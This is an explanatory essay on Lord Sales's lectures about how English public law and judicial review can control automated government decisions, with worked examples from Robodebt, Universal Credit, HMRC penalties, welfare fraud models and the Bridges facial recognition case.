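# Lord Sales on transparency and public law control of automated government decisions

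## What does Lord Sales think automated decisions put at risk?

Governments increasingly use computer systems to decide, or help officials decide, matters such as who gets a benefit, whose visa application needs a closer look, and who must pay a penalty for a late tax return. Public law controls how government uses its powers, and English judges developed it around human officials who could explain themselves in court. Since 2019 Philip Sales, who sits on the UK Supreme Court as Lord Sales, has argued that this law must adapt when a machine makes all or part of a decision.

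He knows the government's side of litigation well from his work as a barrister. According to his official biography, the UK Supreme Court's *Lord Sales*, he became First Treasury Junior Counsel in 1997, the barrister who argues many of the government's most important civil cases. He kept the job under a changed title until he joined the High Court in 2008, then moved up to the Court of Appeal in 2014 and the Supreme Court in January 2019. He has been the Supreme Court's Deputy President since January 2026. The Deputy President oversees the Court's judicial work alongside the President, Lord Reed, according to the government's notice *Appointment of the Deputy President of the Supreme Court*.

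His case is spread over five texts:

- November 2019: Sales's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2019), the Sir Henry Brooke Lecture, which he gave in London for BAILII, a free online library of British and Irish law.
- April 2023: Sales's *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), the keynote address at the Information Law Conference.
- September 2024: Sales's *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), a paper for a conference on automation in public governance in Prato, Italy.
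- August 2025: Sales's *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), the Yong Pung How lecture at Singapore Management University.
- November 2025: Sales's *AI and Public Law* (2025), the keynote at the annual conference of the Government Legal Department, whose lawyers advise and defend ministers.

None of this is law. A Supreme Court judgment binds the courts below it. A lecture binds nobody, including the judge who gave it.

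### What a court looks for

Most of the argument concerns judicial review, the procedure by which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. A decision can be challenged on three main grounds. Illegality means the official exceeded the legal limits of their power. Procedural impropriety is a fault in how the official reached the decision, such as bias or a failure to hear the person affected. Irrationality means the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses. In some cases, mostly about human rights, the judge also asks whether the decision was proportionate.

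The judge does not ask whether the decision was the best one, because Parliament gave the power to decide to the official, not the court. So a successful claimant usually wins a fresh decision, and the official may lawfully reach the same answer again.

English judges developed these grounds by controlling individual officials. As Sales explained in Singapore, they had no concept of the state as a single legal actor, so they got used to examining a particular person's reasoning. This approach is awkward for automated decisions, which may involve no such person. Sales takes some hope from the fact that the same law has already been extended once, from individual administrators to large bureaucracies, but he thinks the hurdles are higher this time.

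In the same lecture he distinguished the values of public law, which are ideals such as dignity, transparency, equality and consistency, from its principles, which are legal standards definite enough for a court to apply. Procedural fairness is a principle. In a 2013 case about the Parole Board, Lord Reed based it on the idea that people are responsible agents who should have a part in decisions about them. Sales also counts Acts of Parliament, including the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Equality Act 2010, as sources of principles. The distinction matters to system designers because an instruction to "be fair" is too vague to program, while they can at least work with a duty to hear the applicant before refusing. It also lets him specify that automation is easy to reconcile with consistency but much harder to reconcile with transparency and non-discrimination.

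### What counts as automated

Sales uses "automated decision-making" (ADM) broadly, for any computer system that makes an official decision or helps with one, down to a simple decision tree. His example from Singapore is a grant for pensioners' electricity bills, where software that would not ordinarily be called intelligent checks eligibility by "if A, then B" rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a narrower category. In November 2025 he defined it as "self-directed and self-adaptive computer activity", whose results even well-informed people cannot predict. Three months earlier he had included small, simple models trained for one task, among them some whose results an expert could predict quite well. The boundary of AI is therefore loose, but this matters little because ADM covers systems on both sides of it.

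In 2023 Sales pointed to a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which listed more than 40 algorithms across the UK public sector. He described several tools, including a Home Office system that searches large streams of data for risks at the border, and a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) model trained on old fraud cases to identify suspicious new requests for benefit advances. For AI in particular, he relied in both of his 2025 lectures on a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. It found that few public bodies had deployed AI widely, though 70% were piloting it or planning to use it. Those findings describe only 2024 and give little information about simpler automation, which can do just as much harm.

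### Who can see inside, and who is in charge

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out how or why a system reached its result. Sales takes three kinds of it from a 2016 article by the researcher Jenna Burrell. Intentional opacity comes from secrecy, usually for commercial reasons. When South Wales Police tried out facial recognition, for example, the software company would not disclose the exact make-up of the photographs it had used to train the system. Technical illiteracy causes opacity because most people cannot read code. It affects the government too, because departments often hire contractors for skills they lack. Intrinsic opacity comes from the method itself. In older statistical methods, a person chooses the variables, and each one gets a number showing how much it contributes. A learning system finds its own patterns and may not provide such numbers, so a tool like the DWP's fraud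 model can be hard to explain even for its makers.

A court can order a company to reveal a secret in confidence, and an expert can explain the code to a judge. Neither helps much if the expert cannot explain why the system flagged one claimant and cleared another.

Sales also asks what part a human plays in a system's decisions. A human *in* the loop takes each decision with the machine's help, as when DWP caseworkers review the claims that the fraud model has flagged. Sales observed in 2023 that lawyers find this comforting. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did in the *Loomis* case of 2016, where the sentencing judge had seen a risk score from a secret algorithm. It upheld the prison sentence because the score had not determined the result. But people can defer to a computer out of habit, which Sales calls automation bias, and then the human in the loop does little more than sign off the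 computer's answer.

A human *over* the loop supervises and steps in when needed. Sweden's student finance board lets software decide some questions about loan repayments, but the law makes its officers take responsibility for those decisions, and people control the appeals. When the human is *out* of the loop, people play little or no part. In 2023 Sales thought it a remote prospect that such systems could run without an unacceptable risk of error, but governments were already using them. Later in the same address he described a computer issuing a £100 penalty on its own for a late tax return.

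### Benefits, each with a price

In his Prato paper, Sales presents digital government as something to embrace. His Singapore lecture contains his fullest list of the benefits he hopes it will bring, and he pairs each one with a risk.

| Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|
| Speed and lower cost | Rigid decisions, and policies that officials oversimplify to suit a computer |
| Accuracy, from patterns people miss | Results that neither citizen nor official can explain |
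| Responsiveness to each person's circumstances | Surveillance, as the state combines health, work, housing and even social media data |
| An audit trail for later review | A trail that nobody can understand |
| Service at any hour | Loss of human contact, and chatbots that mislead people or fail to pass on difficult cases |
| Consistency across very many decisions | One bias or legal error repeated across all of them |

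His evidence for greater accuracy is fairly thin. He cites research in which doctors read heart scans better with AI, and a study in which a Durham police tool predicted reoffending better than experienced officers. Both tasks had factually right or wrong answers, unlike many official decisions. In November 2025 he said AI was not yet well suited to judging, for example, whether somebody is "of good character".

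In 2023, Lord Sales paired accuracy with error, a more obvious opposite than opacity. His example was *HMRC v Tooth*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. A taxpayer had entered a loss in the free-text space of a tax return instead of the box where the Revenue wanted it. The Revenue argued that the return was inaccurate because a computer would read it first, and computers take each box separately. The Court disagreed, reasoning that English words do not change their meaning just because a machine reads them.

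Bias is harder to spot than a misread form. A learning system picks up correlations in its data but cannot distinguish those that officials should act on from those they should ignore. If past decisions were prejudiced, the system learns that prejudice too. Removing race from the data may not help, because other details, such as a person's postcode, can stand in for it. Postcode was one of the 34 pieces of information that the Durham tool used about each person.

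Sales also thinks automated decisions can put dignity at risk. A hearing gives the official useful facts, but it also gives the person the experience of being listened to by another human being, which Sales thinks the law should value for its own sake. He adds that models which predict the future from past conduct leave out people's capacity to change. But he thinks a camera that photographs a number plate and triggers a parking fine is hardly an affront to anyone's dignity, at least if the driver can object.

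### Robodebt

Lord Sales gives an Australian example of error on a massive scale. From 2015 the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with tax office records, and demanded money back where the two seemed not to match. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records showed income over a longer period. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the scheme averaged the tax figure into fortnightly amounts without evidence of when the person had earned the money.

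A claimant might work for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, earning A$26,000, and claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes a benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The claimant was entitled to the full A$600 and owes nothing, but averaging cuts the calculated entitlement to A$200. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all.

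The system's calculation was simple enough for a schoolchild to follow, and nothing about it was intelligent or intrinsically opaque. It relied on an assumption that was wrong for anyone with irregular work, and the system applied it to all of them.

Sales says that the government refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people, a figure he takes from a textbook by Brendan McGurk and Joe Tomlinson. Services Australia's official account, *New robodebt class action settlement*, confirms that the government refunded or cancelled debts but gives no total for the refunds. It lists compensation of about A$112 million, paid in 2022, and a further A$475 million under a settlement that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. SBS News's report on the approval, *Robodebt victims share in millions* (2026), puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The Commonwealth settled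 without admitting liability, but Michelle Rowland, the minister who announced the deal, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

### Rules that cannot bend

Sales's deepest worry in the 2019 lecture is that a rule loses its flexibility once it becomes code. He described law as a sort of algorithm, in which legal result Z follows if factors A, B and C are present, but a person applies it. When a rule written for ordinary cases has to be applied to a strange one, a judge can read it in the light of its purpose or use the flexibility of an open-ended word like "fairness". Much legal change happens through small adjustments of this kind. Sales borrowed an illustration from Richard Susskind, who writes about law and technology. Somebody playing Patience with real cards can break the rules and see what happens, but the computer version doesn't allow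 it.

Sales thinks code leaves no room for what Aristotle called *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity. Aristotle saw that a lawmaker cannot foresee every case, and wanted whoever applies the law to have enough freedom to keep it true to its purpose. Sales thinks that without this freedom, people lose any chance to plead extenuating circumstances or ask for mercy. He also fears a political loss, because people may come to take code for granted and forget that somebody wrote it and that it can be rewritten. This is one reason he wanted an expert public commission to examine it.

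One objection is that an official who can bend the rules for a widow can also bend them for a friend, and Sales himself lists human whim among the things automation might cure. To keep the benefits of both automation and discretion, he would let machines handle most cases and give anyone dissatisfied a more detailed assessment, ending with a human if necessary. That depends on people complaining. Sales notes that drivers rarely use their right to contest a parking fine, and although Robodebt's letters included a request to check or correct income details, many people paid debts they did not owe.

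In 2019 he also conceded that AI is likely to become good at recognising hard cases, since this is ultimately a matter of recognising patterns. He said later systems might refer hard cases to a human, or even decide them as well as a human judge could, "But we are not there yet". In November 2025 he still wanted people in the loop as "safety-valves", particularly in welfare and social housing.

The Patience comparison fits Robodebt's averaging rule better than it fits a large language model, which can vary its answer in response to a plea written in ordinary words. That eases the worry about rigidity but makes decisions less transparent. Anyone can check a fixed rule against the facts of a case, as with the A$5,200 above. If a system is flexible enough to make exceptions, the reasons for its decisions will probably be hard to recover, and a claimant it refuses may never learn why someone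 else was given an exception.

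## Can the rules that bind human officials bind a machine's decision?

A court may have to decide whether a computer had any power to refuse somebody before it asks why they were refused. Sales told his 2023 audience that a public body considering automation should start with the question of power. He also pointed out that several legal tests require a judge to examine the decision-maker's state of mind, for instance what they took into account or whether they had an improper motive; a computer has no motives. Sales had "no doubt" that the law would cope, but he warned that working out how to apply it would not always be easy.

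### May a computer decide at all?

The power to decide is rarely in doubt when an official makes each decision with a machine's help. It becomes doubtful when people only supervise the machine or are not involved at all. In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), HMRC, the UK tax authority, had sent a company a £100 penalty for filing its tax return about six weeks late. A computer had issued the penalty notice automatically. The notice included the words "I attach" but named nobody, according to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017).

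The Taxes Management Act 1970 let an authorised officer set a penalty at whatever amount "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties* explains that the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, decided that this required a human officer. Social security law already allowed a computer to make decisions if an officer was responsible for operating it, but tax law had no equivalent, so the computer-issued penalty was invalid.

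Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows HMRC to do anything that one of its officers may do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section applies as though it had always been in force, except to taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020.

The Court of Appeal has since considered how far section 103 goes in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), a dispute about late-filing penalties that included one of £574,422. The judges held that HMRC no longer had to prove an officer's involvement. They followed the method of interpretation in a Supreme Court judgment from the year before, in which Lord Sales warned against readings that make a provision pointless. But Lady Justice Asplin also wrote that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence", and the court left open whether the section would cover a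 process with no human involvement. Both sides agreed that HMRC's computers did not make decisions themselves, so her remark about AI probably does not bind later courts. HMRC would still be rash to rely on section 103 alone to let a learning system make tax decisions.

Elsewhere judges often have only the words of an older Act. Sales would prefer Parliament to deal with automation expressly, but he doubts it will find the time. Judges generally treat an Act as "always speaking", meaning that its words can cover later inventions. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court held that "newspapers" in a VAT law did not include digital editions, because the two were different kinds of thing. A public body could also argue that it has an implied power to automate, since the law lets it do what is reasonably incidental to its functions.

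Ministers have another possible argument, from the 1943 case *Carltona*. The law treats an official's decision on a minister's behalf as the minister's own, because no minister could attend to everything personally. That practical reason applies even more strongly to a computer handling millions of cases. But *Carltona* covers properly authorised officers, who can use their judgment and answer for it, and Sales warned in 2024 against assuming that it covers software. He suggested treating whatever a system does as the act of the authority that chose it, so that "the will of the computer is the will of the authority". That would make the authority responsible when things go wrong, but it would not establish that Parliament had allowed the authority to use the system.

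The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raises the possibility that a computer's output does not count as a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax debt, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43, interest included, if he paid by the end of January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

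All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would clear the debt. But two of them found for the tax office because, in their view, a decision needed both a conclusion in somebody's mind and an outward act, and the official had never reached a conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought it would upend administrative law if an agency could disown an apparent decision by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", he wrote. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

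Sales cited *Pintarich* as a case about automatically generated letters, but the mistake was largely human. The official had chosen the template and not checked the result. The majority also called the facts quite unusual and accepted that their test might not suit every issue. But if judges applied that test to a system with no human involved, nobody would count as having decided anything, and a citizen might be unable to hold the government to a favourable answer. Kerr's approach avoids this because the test is whether the agency's conduct would look like a decision to outsiders. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article about the case, also argues for a flexible, modern interpretation. English courts are free to take that approach because Australian rulings do not bind them.

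### Discretion and the need for a person

When Parliament gives an official a choice, the official has to exercise it. A department may adopt a general policy, but it must be willing to listen to anyone who says their case is different. If it refuses, it has fettered its discretion. It also acts unlawfully if it lets someone else dictate the result, though it may take advice.

A system that applies one model to everyone can break these rules without anybody intending it. In November 2025 Sales said it "may be unlawful" to use a system for a discretionary power if the person holding that power does not oversee it. He thought officials might have to limit AI to an assisting role, such as raising red flags for a person to look into. He would accept an automated system if the human decision-maker could show three things:

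- They exercised meaningful oversight of the decision, and did more than make a token gesture.
- They had the authority and the competence to change it.
- They considered all the relevant data.

The third requirement is harder to satisfy than it looks. A DWP caseworker who has read every document in a claim flagged by the fraud model may still not have considered all the relevant data if she cannot find out what led to the flag.

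Sales contrasts this with judges' growing acceptance that following a policy consistently is good administration. The Supreme Court has held that a person has a right, in some circumstances, to a decision under the department's own policy, though it does not treat equal treatment as a separate rule of law. This complicates the human check, because an official who overrides the system for one applicant should be able to explain why the next applicant, in much the same circumstances, was treated differently.

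Sometimes the policy itself is rigid because officials wrote it to suit a computer. In Singapore, Sales used the example of *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020). Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, falls as earnings rise. To make the calculation easy to automate, the regulations counted wages in the monthly period when the claimant received them, regardless of when the claimant had earned them. If a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the employer might pay early and put two months' wages into one period.

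In an invented example, a woman earns £1,200 a month, due on the 1st. Her full benefit is £1,000, and it falls by 50p for every pound she earns above £400. Her assessment periods are calendar months. When 1 June is a Sunday, her employer pays her on Friday 30 May.

| | Wages counted in May | Benefit for May | Wages counted in June | Benefit for June | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on the usual days | £1,200 | £600 | £1,200 | £600 | £1,200 |
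| June wages paid early | £2,400 | £0 | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

She has earned the same amount but loses £200, because in June she has no wages to set against the £400 she may earn without losing benefit. Her income also varies sharply from month to month, which makes it harder to pay the rent.

The government argued that it needed simple inputs to calculate awards automatically for millions of people. The Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational, calling the result "perverse". Sales concluded that courts are unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency ahead of individual claimants' rights. *Johnson* supports that up to a point, but the flaw was in a published rule, and anyone could work out from the dates whom it would harm. Irrationality is a demanding test, and it would be much harder to meet if the harm came from patterns inside a learned model.

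### Patterns and relevance

Officials must take account of what the law requires them to consider, and ignore what it rules out. In *Venables*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary setting the sentence tariff for two children who had committed murder should not have been swayed by public demands and newspaper campaigns. To apply this rule, a judge needs to know whether and how a factor influenced the decision.

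Sales relied here on the academic Rebecca Williams, who points out that a machine-learning system detects only that a factor often accompanies an outcome. A fraud model might find, for example, that dishonest claimants often apply for advances after midnight. The hour may improve its predictions, but it has nothing to do with whether a particular person needs money. Many honest people who work late will apply then too.

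Sales takes four checks from another academic, Marion Oswald. He wants judges to examine whether the human decision-maker considered each of them, and they can all be applied to the midnight claims:

- *The link between the inputs and the purpose.* The official should be able to explain and justify why the time of an application matters when deciding whether someone is entitled to an advance.
- *Accuracy in live use.* The model may have worked well on old cases but do worse on this year's claimants.
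- *Factors outside the model.* A letter from an employer confirming night shifts might count for more than the score.
- *Uncertainty about causes.* Late applications may go along with fraud only because both are common among people with chaotic lives.

These are good questions for whoever buys or approves the system. A caseworker with a long queue of claims can hardly investigate how accurate it is in use, so a court would probably have to ask whether somebody more senior did so and passed on the findings. Sales also thinks Parliament's reason for listing a factor matters. A computer may handle the factor well if Parliament wanted consistency, but if Parliament wanted officials to weigh fairness or dignity, a computer may not serve that purpose.

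Discrimination law makes relying on correlation even riskier. Suppose programmers tell a system to predict reoffending as accurately as possible, and it learns to use sex as a predictor. The programmers can say they pursued a neutral aim that had unequal effects, which the law allows if they can justify it. A man assessed by the system can answer that it treated him worse because of his sex. That looks like direct discrimination, which a public authority generally cannot justify. Sales raised this problem in 2023 but did not solve it. He found it difficult because both descriptions seem accurate, and the legal outcome depends on which one the judge adopts.

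### Reasons

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. An Act may require them, and judges usually expect them when a decision resembles a court's. Fairness can also require them, as in *Doody*, where the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary fixing a prisoner's tariff had to show "how his mind is working". A machine may have no mind, but a prisoner would have the same need to know what counted against him if a machine made the decision.

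In his Prato paper, Sales also wanted courts to enforce a duty that applies before a decision is made. When a public body invites someone to comment, fairness may require it to tell them the gist of the case against them. If a system flags a claim because the claimant's address differs from the one on her payslip, telling her so lets her explain that she has just moved. Telling her only that she scored 81 out of 100 would not help her respond.

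Reasons given after a challenge are less trustworthy because an official may, even in good faith, reconstruct the decision to answer the challenge. Judges therefore dislike new reasons that no record from the time supports. They have been more willing to accept later explanations where the official gave no reasons at first. Sales thinks they should be even more willing to do so for automated decisions, because producing reasons at the time of each decision could slow the system. He thinks judges should take particular care if the official responsible for a system cannot personally explain its result.

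This concession seems too generous. A system that can decide in a second can usually save its inputs and settings as it does so, and the authority chose a system whose reasoning it could not easily recover. Sales was stricter elsewhere in the Prato paper. He wrote that if an authority could not explain through evidence how a system made a decision or helped an official make it, courts might have to presume the decision unlawful and have a human retake it.

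Such a presumption would make the body that chose an opaque system bear the consequences of its opacity. Because it covers tools that only assist, it could apply to the DWP's fraud model as well as fully automated penalties. Much would depend on how good an explanation judges demanded. An engineer can describe a model's training and error rate without being able to say why it flagged a particular claimant. If judges accepted that general account, authorities would nearly always escape the presumption. Requiring an explanation of the individual result would rule out many learning systems wherever an official's decision depended on them. Sales did not say which kind of explanation he had in mind. His November 2025 lecture omits both the presumption and the passage about the gist, but he did not withdraw either.

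### Being heard by a person

Procedural fairness can also require a hearing. Lord Hoffmann, a former Law Lord, said that one purpose of a fair hearing is to avoid the "sense of injustice" that the person affected would otherwise feel. Sales connects this with research by Tom Tyler, who found that people are more likely to obey the law voluntarily if they think the authorities treat them fairly, and that the procedure influences them more than the outcome. Sales thinks it may be hard to fit automation in where the law requires a hearing.

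Sales wants a person to listen in some cases but not all. The automatic parking fine is at one extreme, and the Parole Board case of 2013 is at the other, because the prisoner's liberty depended partly on what sort of person he had become. Most welfare and immigration decisions fall in between. Sales said in 2023 that academics and judges had yet to work out what dignity requires from the design of a system, and he does not say in his later papers which decisions need a human listener. He mentions a proposal by the American scholar Andrea Roth that public authorities should submit a "dignity impact statement" when they seek funding, but adds that they may be tempted to treat it as a formality.

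Tyler's findings only partly support the case for a human listener, because they concern whether people think a procedure is fair, and some claimants might prefer a patient chatbot to a rushed official. The stronger argument is that an official can recognise how a refusal will affect somebody and take responsibility for it, even if the claimant would have been just as satisfied with a machine.

### How much is the human check worth?

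Sales's answers to fettering, relevance and dignity all rely on a person actually thinking again. Research gives mixed support for that. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes a 2012 review of 74 papers, which found that people over-relied on computers in many fields, including healthcare. It also describes three more recent Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in total. Participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts, using a written evaluation and a numerical prediction that they were told came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's. In the third experiment, civil servants followed the algorithm's prediction less than the expert's, possibly because a scandal over an algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had just been in the news.

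In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow the score when the teacher with the lowest score had a traditionally Moroccan name. Research on bail in Kentucky also found bias when judges overrode an algorithm. They rejected its recommendation and imposed harsher terms more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones. A human check can therefore reintroduce prejudice, because people choose which results to question.

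Kazim and Tomlinson also report that people rely on a computer more when they are overloaded or its output is hard to verify, and less when a missed error would be serious. A busy caseworker given an unexplained risk score is therefore poorly placed to challenge it. They think courts could use existing law to treat over-reliance as fettering of discretion, a failure to consider relevant matters, or a breach of the duty to make reasonable inquiries, though the courts had not yet done so.

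*State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case, shows how little a court may require of the human decision-maker. The judges thought Eric Loomis had a fair chance to "review and challenge the risk scores", although the method behind them was secret. There was disputed evidence that the tool was less accurate for black defendants, to their disadvantage. The court responded by requiring that sentencing judges be told about such limitations. But a judge cannot work out from a general warning how far to adjust a particular defendant's score. It is also hard to verify that a score was "not determinative", since even an honest judge may not know what sentence they would have passed without seeing it. Sales's three conditions are more demanding, provided courts look for evidence of what reviewers do, such as how long they spend on a case and how often they disagree with the system.

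Large language models, which produce text in response to ordinary writing, raise a different problem for his argument. In Singapore, Sales described them as capable of human-like text and reasoning. Yet in 2024 and again in November 2025, his discussion of fettering treated automated systems as rule-based programs that apply rigid criteria, which is hard to reconcile with his own definition of AI as self-adaptive and unpredictable. If a language model does make an exception in response to an unusual plea, the legal objection shifts from rigidity to delegation, because the machine is exercising a judgment that Parliament gave to somebody else. Consistency is also a less certain benefit if two people in the same circumstances get different answers because they described those circumstances differently.

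Judges distrust reasons given after a decision because people rationalise. A language model can write fluent reasons at the moment of decision, but they deserve the same suspicion. The model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the result. The letter in Pintarich was clear and official, but it did not match what the official had decided.

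Suppose a model refuses a housing application, and its written explanation is that the applicant has not proved her connection to the area. She finds the proof and applies again, but the model refuses her a second time because of a gap in her address history, which was also the real reason for the first refusal. The council could have discovered this by running her application with the proof added, and then with the gap filled, repeating each test enough times to allow for chance variation. The applicant could not run these tests because she has no access to the system.

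## Can one person's court challenge expose a faulty system?

Judicial review is poorly suited to making an authority test a system that the applicant cannot test herself. The court usually deals with one decision at a time, mostly on paper, and normally relies on the authority's account of the facts. It can easily miss a fault that shows up only across thousands of decisions.

In an invented example, a benefits authority uses a tool to score claims for fraud risk. The claimants include 100,000 honest people, 10,000 of whom belong to one ethnic group.

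| | Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ethnic group | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,800 | 2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,400 | 2.4% |

Each of the 2,400 people sees at most one flag, and some may not know that a computer was involved. A law centre that helped 40 of them would expect about ten to come from the ethnic group. It could learn little from that number unless it also knew how many people in each group had claimed without any trouble. Finding the threefold difference requires the authority's records, and those records must include ethnicity.

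An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel reports that the DWP analysed its own fraud model for benefit advances and found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was in a couple. An individual claimant could not have discovered these disparities. They do not prove that the model is unfair, since real fraud rates may also differ between groups.

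### Getting the evidence

In his Prato paper, Sales proposed changes to court procedure that would help such a claimant, and he repeated most of them in November 2025.

| Usual practice | Sales's proposal for automated decisions |
|---|---|
| The authority need not disclose documents unless the court orders it | Disclosure of the code, in a confidentiality ring if it is commercially sensitive |
| Written evidence and few experts | More expert evidence, with cross-examination if necessary |
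| The duty of candour may not begin until a judge lets the claim proceed | The duty begins before the claimant issues the claim |
| A three-month limit for bringing a claim | Judges extend the limit more readily |
| Separate claims, even about the same algorithm | Test cases or group claims |
| The claimant has to show what went wrong | The authority has to explain the system if there are signs of a wider fault |

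A confidentiality ring is a small group of people, usually lawyers and experts, who may see secret material if they promise not to pass it on. It protects a supplier's code from competitors. It may also exclude the claimant, who would then have to take her lawyers' word for what they had found.

Judges already accept expert evidence when a claimant alleges a serious technical error in the reasoning for a decision, and Sales thinks many challenges to automated decisions would qualify. He also expects lawyers to rely more on training manuals and documents from the design stage. Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens made many of these points earlier in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*. They warn that design documents describe what officials intended, which may differ from what the system does.

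The duty of candour requires a public body to give the court a full and accurate account of the relevant facts, including those that damage its case. Judges have disagreed about when it begins. In 2022 the Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two or more judges, accepted that it covers letters exchanged before a claim. In 2023 it held that the duty usually begins when a judge grants permission, the stage that filters out hopeless claims. Sales prefers the earlier starting point for automated decisions. This is probably the most useful procedural change he proposes, because a claimant may otherwise be unable to get the information about the system that they need to obtain permission.

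Candour still depends on the government examining its own files properly. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a 2018 case about unaccompanied children in France seeking transfer to the UK. The Home Office left out evidence, which misled the High Court on three important points. The Court of Appeal called this a serious breach of the duty of candour, though it did not find that the Home Office had necessarily acted in bad faith. The penalties are also limited. A judge can award costs or draw conclusions against the authority, but a lack of candour in court does not automatically make the original decision unlawful.

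Fairness sometimes requires more than candour. In the 2008 *Eisai* case, the body that advises the NHS on medicines refused to give a drug company a fully working copy of the model it used to assess whether a drug was cost-effective. The Court of Appeal held that the refusal was unfair. A working copy of the fraud tool would let the claimant's expert change one detail at a time and see what triggered the flag.

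The authority would no doubt reply that fraudsters could use the copy too. That argument has succeeded under freedom of information law. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) describes how the Public Law Project asked for the criteria that a Home Office tool uses to pick out possible sham marriages. The Home Office refused, two tribunals upheld the refusal, and the criteria remain secret. In judicial review, a confidentiality ring could answer much of this objection.

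The time limit is a different problem, because a claimant must act promptly, and within three months of when the grounds for the claim first arose. Someone flagged in January who reads about the disparity in October is too late unless a judge extends the limit. Someone flagged in September could still bring a test case, so the limit matters most once the authority has stopped using the tool.

Cost is another obstacle. In 2019 Sales admitted that having experts on both sides would be slow and expensive. He saw "no easy way round this" unless the court could send the code to a neutral expert or to his proposed algorithm commission. He did not say who should pay. The loser normally pays the winner's costs. A judge can cap them in a public-interest case, but only after the court has given permission for the claim to proceed, when the claimant may already have paid an expert. A group claim would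 divide the cost among the claimants, but even if all 600 people joined, they would still have no figures for the people the tool did not flag.

Sinclair says there have been very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK over the past ten years, even though automation is widespread. Counting only judgments understates the effect of litigation, because the government sometimes gives way before a court rules. In 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using a tool that graded visa applications after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it. The agreement helped later applicants but left no ruling for other claimants to use.

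### Making the authority explain

If there are signs of a systemic fault, Sales would have the authority explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's case. He bases this on the familiar idea that whoever holds the information should provide it. In a 2023 case from the Bahamas, a campaign group said it would have to abandon its claim if the court made it put up money for the other side's costs. The group had not said whether its supporters could pay, and the Privy Council held this against it. Sales would apply the same reasoning to government departments.

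Discrimination law already works in a similar way. Under section 136 of the Equality Act, once a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the other side must show that it did not discriminate. In both cases the claimant needs some evidence to start with, and a single flag is very little. Early candour might provide the missing evidence. Her lawyer could ask for the error rates by ethnic group, and the authority would have to answer truthfully, but it might turn out that nobody had measured them.

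The duty of inquiry, which comes from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, could help. It requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to get the information needed for a decision. Sales suggests that it could include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias in a system the authority chooses to use. The claimant could then win by showing that the authority had not examined that risk, without proving the 6% and 2% herself. But courts generally let the authority decide how far to inquire, so a fairly superficial test might be enough.

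Shifting the burden therefore works only alongside early candour and a duty to measure. Even then, Sales mainly shifts the burden of explaining, and a department might explain a bad system very well. Tomlinson and colleagues see a strong case for making the government produce the evidence, because automation gives it relatively easy access to the data. A court could go further and require the department to justify the difference between 6% and 2%. Sales suggested in 2024 that courts might presume an unexplained decision unlawful, but that would not force the department to justify the difference, because it would have given an explanation.

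### Facial recognition in South Wales

The best example of a successful challenge is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). In April 2017 the force began a trial of live facial recognition. Cameras captured the faces of people in public places, and software compared them with a watchlist made from police images. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use on two occasions. Sales set out what happened in his Singapore lecture:

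| Issue | Divisional Court | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: did the law set clear enough limits? | Yes: data-protection law, a national camera code and the force's own policies were enough | No: officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where |
| Equality duty: had the police done enough about possible bias? | Yes: there was no evidence at the time that the software discriminated | No: the police had to take positive steps to find out, and had not |

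A professor of computer science explained that the software's accuracy depended heavily on the faces used to train it. The supplier would not disclose the details, but a senior employee said the training set had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Sales noted that the judges had to examine this evidence in more detail than is usual in judicial review.

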